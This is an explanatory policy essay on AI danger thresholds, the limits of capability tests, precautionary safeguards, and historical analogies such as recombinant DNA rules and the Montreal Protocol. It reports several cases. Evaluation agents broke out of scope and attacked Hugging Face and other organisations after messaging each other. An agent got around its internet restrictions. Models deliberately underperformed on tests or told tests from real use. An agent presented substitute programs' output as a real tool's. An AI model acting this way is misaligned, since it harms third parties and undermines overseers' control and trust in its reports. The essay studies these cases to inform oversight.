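The developer could act at 16 hours instead of waiting for a value it cannot measure. If the doubling time were three months, the protection would start about a month too late. If it were four months, the protection would start only about six weeks earlier than necessary. If it were seven months, it would start about eight months early, which might be expensive. Longer and harder tasks would allow a more precise choice, but researchers have to build them faster than models learn to complete them.

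Some protections take much longer than eight months. If a new law took two years and capabilities doubled every three months, the trigger in this example would be about 19 minutes. METR's table of January 2026 gives a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, so work on such a law would have had to start before then. If legislators passed the law in advance and needed only three months to bring it into force, the trigger would rise to 40 hours. The higher trigger would leave far more time before the law had to apply, but 40 hours is well beyond what METR can currently measure.

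## When tests cannot say whether a threshold has been crossed

Once models had mastered most of METR's longest tasks, developers could no longer use those tasks to tell whether a model had crossed some thresholds. Tests of biological knowledge had already become inconclusive in 2025, when two companies had to decide how to treat models they could not show to be either dangerous or safe. The same question arose about cyberattacks in 2026, and some of the tests caused real damage.

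### Capability tests as lower bounds

A capability test can show that a model can do something, but it is much worse at showing that a model cannot. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, therefore describe test results as lower bounds on what a model can do. If a model fails to break into a test computer, the evaluators may have given it poor instructions, unsuitable tools or too few attempts, and someone else may later succeed with the same model.

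The main example is a test in which models had to exploit a common type of software flaw. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 5% of cases. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. With it, the model succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and in all of them when allowed several attempts. A developer with a trigger at 50% would have cleared the model on the first result, although the model already had the ability.

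The danger from an ability that tests miss depends on who might find it. To rule out misuse, evaluators only need to be better than the likely attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. That is realistic against amateurs, especially if the evaluators have a version without safety training, but much harder against a state. If attackers steal the weights, the evaluators lose most of their advantage. A model acting on its own might also use abilities that no evaluator had found, or deliberately do badly on a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

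A pass can also be misleading. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) warns that a model with web access may look up an answer it was supposed to work out. Even if a model passes a written biology test without looking up answers, the result does not show how much the model would help someone in a laboratory.

### How the gap can grow

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, turn the idea of a lower bound into a simple model. They place danger on a single scale, which in their examples runs from 0 to 10. A model has a true level, y, and the developer's estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. Tests for levels above y always fail. Tests for levels below it detect the danger at a rate k, which measures how sensitive they are. The chance that the tests have found nothing above some level m is:

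e^(−k(y − m))

As y rises, the average gap between the true and measured levels grows at first and then settles near 1/k. The developer then underestimates the danger by an average of about 0.5 if k is 2, or about 2 if k is 0.5.

This steady gap depends on having equally sensitive tests at every level. Suppose that nobody has had the resources to build good tests for levels above 6, so k falls to 0.1 there. The dangerous threshold is at 5, and the model's true level rises to 10:

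| Sensitivity of the tests | Average gap at level 6 | Average gap at level 10 | Chance that no test has detected the crossing by level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 0.5 | 0.5 | Almost zero |
| 0.5 throughout | 1.9 | 2.0 | 8% |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 9% |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 41% |

Good tests at low levels still catch most crossings of a threshold at 5, because they cover the range just above it. They don't help if the threshold is beyond the range they cover. With a threshold at 8, the chance of missing the crossing is 82%, however good the tests below 6 are. The measured danger also levels off while the true danger keeps rising, which a developer could easily mistake for a real plateau.

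A developer that tested only for the most severe dangers would have little idea how quickly its models were approaching the threshold, and might have no protections ready when a test detected that they had crossed it. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the testing effort between severe dangers and those just beyond the current estimate.

The numbers are illustrative and do not come from real tests. The model also assumes that tests never give false alarms, so passing a test always proves that the danger is real. In biology, companies' models passed most of the available tests, but the companies still could not tell whether the models were dangerous.

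### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

Anthropic's policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, was for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also applied to any model that Anthropic had not shown to be sufficiently far below that threshold, even if tests had not shown that the model crossed it.

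Anthropic had cleared Claude Sonnet 3.7 under this rule in early 2025, but noticed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons and began preparing stronger safeguards. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of those tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic released it with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model was over the threshold, though it had not concluded that it was. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine its status. The rule still distinguished between models, since Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model from the same generation, was not close to the threshold.

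The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and replies and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, and staff would have a better chance of noticing. The classifiers sometimes blocked legitimate questions and needed moderate extra computing power. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further testing showed the model did not need them.

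OpenAI faced a similar decision two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. Its policy required stronger safeguards for models with "High" biological capability, meaning that they could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. The evidence was mixed:

- On questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, ChatGPT agent did no better than OpenAI's earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%.
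- It got the best score of any tested model on questions about faulty laboratory procedures, but scored below the median of 42% for scientists with PhDs.
- It answered four of ten very difficult questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for the earlier model o3.
- When it could not install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the real tool's.
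- Seven experts thought it could help trained researchers a great deal, but that its mistakes could cost someone with less experience months of work.

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI rated the system High, even though it said it had no definitive evidence of such a capability. Its earlier models were already close to that rating. Each recent improvement looked small, but OpenAI believed that several together could take a model over the threshold. A company that only compares each model with the one before it could miss the crossing, because no single release would look alarming.

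Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who could not say for sure that the model was dangerous but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without such safeguards. In its *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised the decision as the kind of precaution that new technologies need. In August OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating, again without definitive evidence.

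### The laboratory trial

The obvious way to settle the matter was to test whether AI helps novices do real laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest such trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and AI models (77 people). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a Massachusetts laboratory on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods, and the AI models' safety classifiers were switched off.

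The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The result was compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

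Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

Anterola and colleagues suggested that a biological trigger might apply when a model doubles an attacker's overall chance of success. The interval for the core tasks includes both no effect and a doubling. The results therefore could not have shown whether the models had reached such a trigger, even if the trial had exactly replicated the real danger.

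#### Why the result was unclear

The trial was too small for tasks this hard. When planning it, Hong and colleagues assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual success rates were lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help, just as a failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

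Other measurements suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching someone.

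The trial could have understated the danger, because a more skilled user might have got more out of the same models. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and those who used it most did no better at growing cells. The trial could also have overstated the danger, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain dangerous materials or join the separate tasks into one project.

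The models were out of date by the time the results appeared. The trial began on 26 June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 was available for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. Hong and colleagues published their paper on 18 February 2026, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. They warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. No comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published by early October 2026.

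The laboratory work took eight weeks, but another six months passed before publication. Faster analysis could shorten the delay considerably. The trial would still be too small, though, and recruiting four times as many people could add back some of the time saved.

### The grey zone

Six days after the trial's publication, Anthropic replaced its safety policy, writing that the old policy's capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models now passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

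Anthropic uses the term "zone of ambiguity" for the range in which evidence can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. The company was loosening some earlier commitments when it gave this account, so it had a reason to stress how hard the thresholds were to apply. However, Hong and colleagues' wide intervals suggest that the thresholds were in fact hard to apply.

The ambiguity also made the thresholds less useful for persuading others. Anthropic had hoped to show governments and competitors evidence that a model had crossed a threshold and ask them to act too. It found that uncertainty about a crossing justified protecting its own models but was a poor argument for industry-wide rules.

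Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, drew a similar lesson. He had imagined a single "risk line" that companies would reach early enough to avoid imposing serious risk on the public, but late enough for the evidence to win support for worldwide action. More than nine months of effort after Anthropic activated ASL-3 had still not produced compelling evidence that the risk was high. He concluded that it had been a mistake to expect one line to meet both conditions.

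His argument allows for two thresholds. A company can strengthen its own safeguards when it can no longer show that the risk is low, and governments can require stronger evidence before imposing measures that bind everyone. But models may spend a long time between the two thresholds while becoming more capable.

Anthropic had a similar problem with a threshold in its policy that did not concern biology. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Instead of relying on that judgment alone, it began publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models.

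### GPT-6 Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI went from doubt to a firm conclusion about a cyber threshold in less than four weeks. Its policy has a "Critical" level above High. A model reaches Critical if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important computer systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

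In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. The company tightened security around the model, monitored what it did during training and testing, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter requirements.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was Critical. The model had scored perfectly on a test of attacks on known flaws, but it might have seen some of those flaws in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August. Astra did much better than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate work led by experts, it discovered new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating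 system and combined them into working attacks.

A lower bound was enough here because the test task was close to the dangerous task. An attack on a test computer either works or fails, and it hurts nobody, so success showed directly that Astra had the ability. No safe test could show this as directly for biological weapons.

The classification still required judgment. The definition refers to many important systems, while OpenAI's published account of the expert work describes one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also chose the threshold, ran the tests and decided the result. But a lower rating would have served its commercial interest, so the finding is more credible than an announcement that the model was safe would have been.

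OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. A limited set of organisations got access first, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the model's most powerful cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers. In the company's tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because about one in 12 still got past the model's own refusals, OpenAI also relied on other layers of protection. It expected those protections to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems.

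### Incidents that came to light afterwards

While OpenAI was assessing Astra, it was also dealing with an attack by some of its other models. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

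After an independent investigation, METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation would score them.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Some of the public therefore learned of the risk from these evaluations up to three months late.

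None of the models in the Hugging Face attack had a Critical rating. Astra was the first model to receive one, and OpenAI says Astra took no part. A capability threshold measures how well a model can attack a system, but the harm in July also depended on whether the agents stayed within their task and whether the test environment contained them. A model below the highest threshold can still do serious damage if it goes beyond its task and gets out of the test environment.

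The attack shows that the usual remedy for weak tests, giving a model better tools, more time and fewer restrictions to try to bring out its full ability, also makes the tests more dangerous. OpenAI believes the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the attack. Barnett and Thiergart warned in 2024 that testing a finished model might come too late if the model is misaligned, because it could already cause harm during training and internal use.

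#### Testing whether a model stays within bounds

After the attack, OpenAI built a new test in which agents faced extremely hard tasks and could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried this in 56% of cases. Astra never did, and OpenAI called it its most aligned model so far.

Such a test can reveal bad behaviour but cannot prove that a model will behave well. On 28 September the UK AI Security Institute published results from a different set-up, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that, in a full simulation, Astra attacked targets outside its task without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was safer than its predecessor in the first test but more dangerous in this one, perhaps because this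 one required more skill to complete. A developer that had seen only the first result could have greatly underestimated the danger.

### Whether thresholds or incidents changed behaviour

Thresholds clearly changed some decisions before any comparable incident. Anthropic and OpenAI added biological safeguards in 2025, when no one had shown that their models had helped anyone make a weapon. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better classifiers, and that other companies later adopted some similar protections. These measures let the companies keep releasing models and did not burden them very much.

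The more disruptive decisions came after the incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest one on 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

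OpenAI paused some work on Astra on 7 August because it could not rule out the Critical level, which was the sort of response its threshold was meant to produce. But OpenAI had discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack less than three weeks earlier, so nobody can know whether the threshold alone would have led it to act as firmly.

Further events in September suggest that incidents had the stronger effect on training. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident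 in additional safeguards.

Tests still affected what was released to the public. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. These tests measured the model's behaviour rather than its capability.

An incident can persuade people who would dispute a test score, because the harm has already happened and outsiders can often see it. But a company can safely wait for an incident only if the first one is survivable. The attack on Hugging Face was survivable and led to better protection, but the first serious misuse of a model to make a biological weapon might not be.

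### Who should have to prove what

When tests cannot show whether a technology has crossed a danger threshold, the level of control depends on the default that a company or regulator follows. Under a *cautious default*, it applies safeguards unless someone shows that the risk is low. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4. Under a *permissive default*, it applies no safeguards until someone shows that the risk is high, as the US Public Health Service did with leaded petrol in 1926.

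A rough calculation can help in choosing between them. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, H the expected yearly harm from a dangerous model without safeguards, e the share of the harm that the safeguards would prevent, and C their yearly cost. The safeguards are worth having if p × e × H is greater than C, or:

p > C / (e × H)

Here are the break-even chances for two measures, with invented figures:

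| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of harm prevented | Break-even chance if H is $2 billion | Break-even chance if H is $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on dangerous requests | $50 million | 50% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Withholding the model | $5 billion | 100% | Never worthwhile | 10% |

When filters cost little to run, even a small chance of danger justifies using them by default. Withholding the model requires stronger evidence, unless the possible harm is very large. The burden of proof should therefore depend on the measure. Anthropic found that it could apply ASL-3 safeguards on its own at reasonable cost, but it doubts that this will be true of higher levels. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the world's most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

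A cautious default burdens the developer and the researchers whose legitimate requests a model refuses, while a permissive one burdens the possible victims of an attack.

Both drawbacks grow over time. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution that it might later remove, and they were still in place nine months later. If tests never resolve the doubt, safeguards meant to be temporary become permanent. But a permissive default would have left several increasingly capable models without safeguards during those nine months.

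Critics of a cautious default can cite Barnett and Thiergart's own argument that tests give only lower bounds. If so, no test can prove that the risk is low, and a developer could never earn an exemption. In practice the standard is less strict, because a model that fails even easy tests, despite serious efforts to help it pass, is unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 3.7 this way. The objection becomes stronger as models improve, because few new models will fail the easy tests, and a safeguard that applies to every new model no longer identifies the most dangerous ones.

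Under a permissive default, a company can go without safeguards until there is conclusive evidence of danger. For biological weapons, that evidence might come only from the catastrophe that the safeguards were supposed to prevent. The default also gives companies a reason to avoid difficult tests, since a company that runs none will never find a reason to restrict its product. Under a cautious default, a company that wants to avoid the cost of safeguards has to pay for better evidence. This gives it a motive to design studies that produce reassuring results, so the evidence is more convincing if someone else runs the studies.

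## Keeping controls and technologies correctable

Any default a regulator chooses will sometimes be wrong. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting could prevent such mistakes while a technology is young, so he advised people to favour decisions they can easily correct. He called this property corrigibility. A plainer word is *correctability*, meaning how quickly and cheaply people can discover and undo a mistaken decision.

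### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge thought that people cannot foresee the effects of a new technology well enough to weigh them by their probabilities. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that nobody in 1908 could have predicted what cars would do to the air. But people can often judge what would follow if a decision turned out to be wrong. A decision is highly correctable if people would discover a mistake quickly, the mistake would do little harm in the meantime, and they could fix it cheaply.

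Collingridge thought that two other pieces of advice, to choose systems that are easy to control and to keep future options open, came to the same thing. According to *Considering the dilemma of societal alignment* (Ribeiro, Shapira and colleagues, 2020), in practice he wanted people to keep technologies reversible, develop alternatives in parallel and monitor for errors.

A simple formula combines his criteria:

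cost of a mistake = yearly harm × (years to discover it + years to undo it) + cost of undoing it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology comes in a rigid and a flexible design, and that either would do $10 million of harm a year if it proved dangerous. With the rigid design, discovering the danger would take ten years, and replacing the technology would take ten more and cost $50 million, so the mistake would cost $250 million in total. With the flexible design, discovery would take two years, and replacement would take one more and cost $5 million, for a total of $35 million. If the flexible design costs $20 million more upfront, it is worth choosing when the chance of danger is above about 9%.

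Entrenchment raises every term in the formula except the harm per unit of use. As a technology spreads, people build other technologies around it, so changing it means changing them too. Leaded petrol let manufacturers build engines that would have knocked on ordinary fuel, and refineries, filling stations and millions of car owners came to depend on it.

#### Objections to the remedy

Correctability costs money, as Collingridge admitted. Croy objects that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without the predictions that Collingridge thought impossible. In the example, with a yearly harm of $1 million instead of $10 million, the flexible design would be worth its extra cost only if the chance of danger were above 32%. A car maker in 1908 could not have made this calculation for air pollution, or even worked out what monitoring would cost.

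Collingridge answered part of this objection by arguing that people can judge how flexible a system is from the system itself, without knowing what will happen to it. That is enough to rank two designs by flexibility, but it doesn't show whether the more flexible one is worth its drawbacks. The objection is therefore strongest when flexibility is expensive or the goal is urgent, as in the search for an AIDS treatment. It matters much less for precautions that take little money or effort, such as a permit that expires after two years unless someone renews it.

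Croy also thinks Collingridge exaggerated our ignorance. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of petrol cars. Where very little is known, Croy recommends pursuing a variety of designs, some of them correctable, and narrowing the choice as evidence comes in. This is sensible advice for most technologies, but it is riskier for one with a catastrophic threshold, because any laboratory pursuing one of the designs could cross it.

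Another criticism concerns who decides that something is a mistake. Collingridge used the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield farming in poor countries, as an example of technical success and social failure. Harvests grew, but the gains went mainly to farmers who already had credit, land and machinery. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that he blamed this on poor understanding of how the new methods would interact with society, and did not ask whose interests had shaped their design. He wanted monitors from a range of backgrounds and as little secrecy as possible, but left the monitoring largely to experts and officials. People harmed by a technology can then have no way to get it corrected, even if it looks easy to correct to those who run it.

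Genus and Stirling are more sympathetic to Collingridge. They find that writers on responsible innovation cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with his arguments. They read him as wanting to give society more influence over technology and established interests less. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of technology, thinks that a true dilemma has no solution, but he allows for tentative, experimental ways of living with one, which seems to be what Collingridge offered. People still have to choose controls in ignorance, but correctability reduces the harm if they choose badly.

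### Recombinant DNA: rules that began strict

A rule can also be a mistake, so it needs to be correctable. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and relatives of the bacterium live in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread the genes, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to pause the most worrying kinds of work until they knew more.

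About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger, and that some experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment:

| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
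| P1 | Ordinary good laboratory practice |
| P2 | Limited access, and safety cabinets for work that throws droplets into the air |
| P3 | Air flowing into the laboratory and not out of it, with most work in safety cabinets |
| P4 | A sealed area with airlocks, showers, closed glove cabinets, and treatment of all waste and outgoing air |

The guidelines also required biological containment, which meant using bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. EK1 was K-12, a standard strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories for decades. EK2 was a version so disabled that no more than one cell in 100 million should survive in nature. EK3 was an EK2 strain whose weakness researchers had confirmed in animal tests. Inserting random pieces of primate DNA required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. The NIH prohibited six kinds of experiment, including the transfer of genes for powerful toxins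 and any deliberate release.

People could still learn whether these rules were too strict. British volunteers had already swallowed large numbers of K-12 bacteria, which disappeared from their intestines within days. In June 1977, infectious disease specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed failed attempts to make K-12 cause disease, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to make it capable of causing an epidemic.

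The NIH also tested the fear directly, inside a P4 laboratory. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues put the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into disabled *E. coli*. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. None of these mice became infected. The experiment covered only one virus in one kind of host, so it could not show that every combination was safe. But it was a demanding test, because infection in a mouse is easy to detect and the researchers had made it as easy as they could for the virus to escape from the bacteria.

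The NIH relaxed its controls in stages, starting in December 1978, when it lowered the required containment for many experiments and exempted others. In January 1980 it moved most work with K-12 to the lowest containment level, and over the next two years it exempted most routine experiments. Most special restrictions had ended about eight years after the call for a pause.

The delay hampered some researchers. In September 1978 a Harvard team under Walter Gilbert flew to Porton Down, a British military research centre, to try to clone the human insulin gene in a P4 laboratory. The attempt failed, and a rival group succeeded first using chemically synthesised DNA, which the guidelines did not cover.

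The NIH could correct the rules because they were guidelines attached to research funding, and its director could amend them after public comment. Congress considered several bills on the subject in 1977 but passed none. A statute that set containment levels would probably have taken longer to relax. The danger also came from research rather than from a product in wide use, and Parson finds in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that societies have tended to manage this type of risk well. Few laboratories did the work, one agency paid for much of it, and no industry yet depended on it. These advantages had begun to disappear by the time the rules were relaxed, when companies were preparing to sell drugs made by the new method.

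### The Montreal Protocol: rules that began loose

In September 1987 the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut the production and use of CFCs by half over about a decade, although scientists had not yet established what caused the ozone hole. The figure was a compromise between governments and was not based on any estimate of a safe level. CFCs last so long that the cut would have been too small to stop chlorine from building up in the stratosphere.

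Richer countries then tightened the schedule twice in five years:

| Agreement | Cuts in CFCs from the 1986 level |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze in 1989, 20% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% by 1995, 85% by 1997, 100% by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% by 1994, 100% by 1996, with exemptions for essential uses |

Poorer countries had longer, and from 1990 a fund paid for by richer ones helped them to switch. They stopped most production in 2010.

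The treaty already allowed for this kind of correction. At least every four years, starting in 1990, the parties must review the controls in light of new evidence. Expert panels start work at least a year before each review and report on the science, the environmental effects, and the technical and economic options. Any country can then propose an *adjustment*, a change to the cuts for a substance that the treaty already covers. The other countries receive the proposal at least six months before they meet.

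The parties try to reach consensus on adjustments. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, and since the London changes it has had to include a majority of the richer countries voting and a majority of the poorer ones. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and takes effect six months after formal notification, without ratification by national parliaments. Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

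The procedure therefore lets countries make the most predictable correction, a faster cut in a known danger, much more easily than by negotiating a new treaty. It helped that producers were finding substitutes. After a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was thinning outside Antarctica too, DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them. A quick procedure would have achieved much less if the industry had still insisted that CFCs were irreplaceable.

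Some of the substitutes were mistakes as well. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do not destroy ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce them. Monitoring also exposed cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and later work traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon after the discovery.

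The damage persisted after the rules were corrected. According to an international scientific assessment in 2022, Antarctic ozone was expected to return to its 1980 level in about 2066, almost 80 years after the treaty. Although the rule was highly correctable by Collingridge's test, little could be done about the gas already in the air.

### How far past a threshold is too far?

If a technology has already crossed its danger threshold, bringing it back below the threshold quickly may still prevent the worst. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, calculate how quickly this must happen for a fold, the common kind of tipping point at which a stable state disappears.

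There is time to retreat because, in the picture of the ball in the valley, the ball rolls away only slowly at first when the valley disappears. If the valley re-forms before the ball has gone too far, it rolls back. Let R be the furthest that conditions go beyond the threshold and t the total time they spend beyond it. The system recovers if:

d × R × t² ≤ 16

The number d describes how quickly the system reacts. It is the square of the recovery rate just below the threshold, divided by the remaining distance to the threshold. Because t is squared, a system can withstand an overshoot four times as large if it lasts half as long.

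Ritchie and colleagues illustrate the law with a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon. Warm land draws in moist air from the ocean, and the rain releases heat that draws in more. If the region reflects too much sunlight, the cycle stops. The model puts the threshold at a reflectivity of about 0.53, compared with 0.47 today. They raised the reflectivity past the threshold and brought it back in four ways, with time in the model's own units:

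| Peak above the threshold (R) | Time above the threshold (t) | R × t² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8 | 0.6 | Monsoon recovers |
| 0.02 | 11 | 2.4 | Monsoon recovers |
| 0.027 | 12.7 | 4.4 | Borderline |
| 0.03 | 13.3 | 5.3 | Monsoon shuts down |

The last two rows are similar, and an observer would have struggled to tell them apart until it was too late to change course.

Late action is even more dangerous than the square suggests, because a slow response usually also lets conditions go further past the threshold. Ritchie and colleagues assume a smooth rise and fall, shaped like a parabola near its peak. Then, if conditions cross the threshold at a given speed and take twice as long to return, they also go twice as far beyond it. This makes R × t² eight times as large, which in the second row would raise it from 2.4 to about 19, far beyond the point of recovery. Crossing twice as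 fast shortens the time available to return by only about a fifth, so a prompt response matters more than a slow approach.

The time available to correct an overshoot depends on how quickly the system reacts. If a system recovers from small disturbances five times more slowly, the same overshoot can last five times as long. The Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation reacts slowly, so it might survive a period with too much fresh water from melting ice. But signs of trouble also take longer to appear in slow systems, so some of the extra time will pass before anyone knows there is a problem.

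The law also holds only when conditions change slowly compared with the system's own reactions, and using it requires an estimate of the threshold, which people often lack. When random shocks are strong, even lingering just below the threshold is dangerous, and the probability of collapse then depends on how high conditions go and how long they stay there.

The law also assumes that someone can bring conditions back below the threshold. A government can lower emissions, and a company can withdraw an AI service. But a developer who publishes the weights of a dangerous model cannot recall them, so the time above the threshold has no end and no overshoot is small enough to be safe. Before taking a step, people should therefore ask whether they could reverse it and how long that would take from the first sign of trouble.

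### Resilience instead of early restriction

If people can't locate a threshold, they can try to make crossing it less harmful. This idea is central to the AI policy that Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly even after the technology works. That would leave time to notice harm and respond. They recommend measures that would help in many possible futures, such as reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening computer defences.

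They also think that restricting who may build powerful AI can do harm. If only a few companies may develop it, power becomes more concentrated, and a flaw in one company's model can affect almost everybody. Training a model to refuse harmful requests also has limits, because the model often has too little information to identify a request's purpose. An email asking someone to open an attachment may be part of an ordinary sales campaign or a fraud. An email filter that checks the attachment has a better chance of stopping the fraud, whoever wrote the message.

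Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes a related case in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). At first, only a few developers can afford to produce a new AI ability, but the cost falls until many people can. Toner calls the time in between an *adaptation buffer* and argues that governments should use it to prepare, because trying to keep the ability scarce forever would fail or require very intrusive controls.

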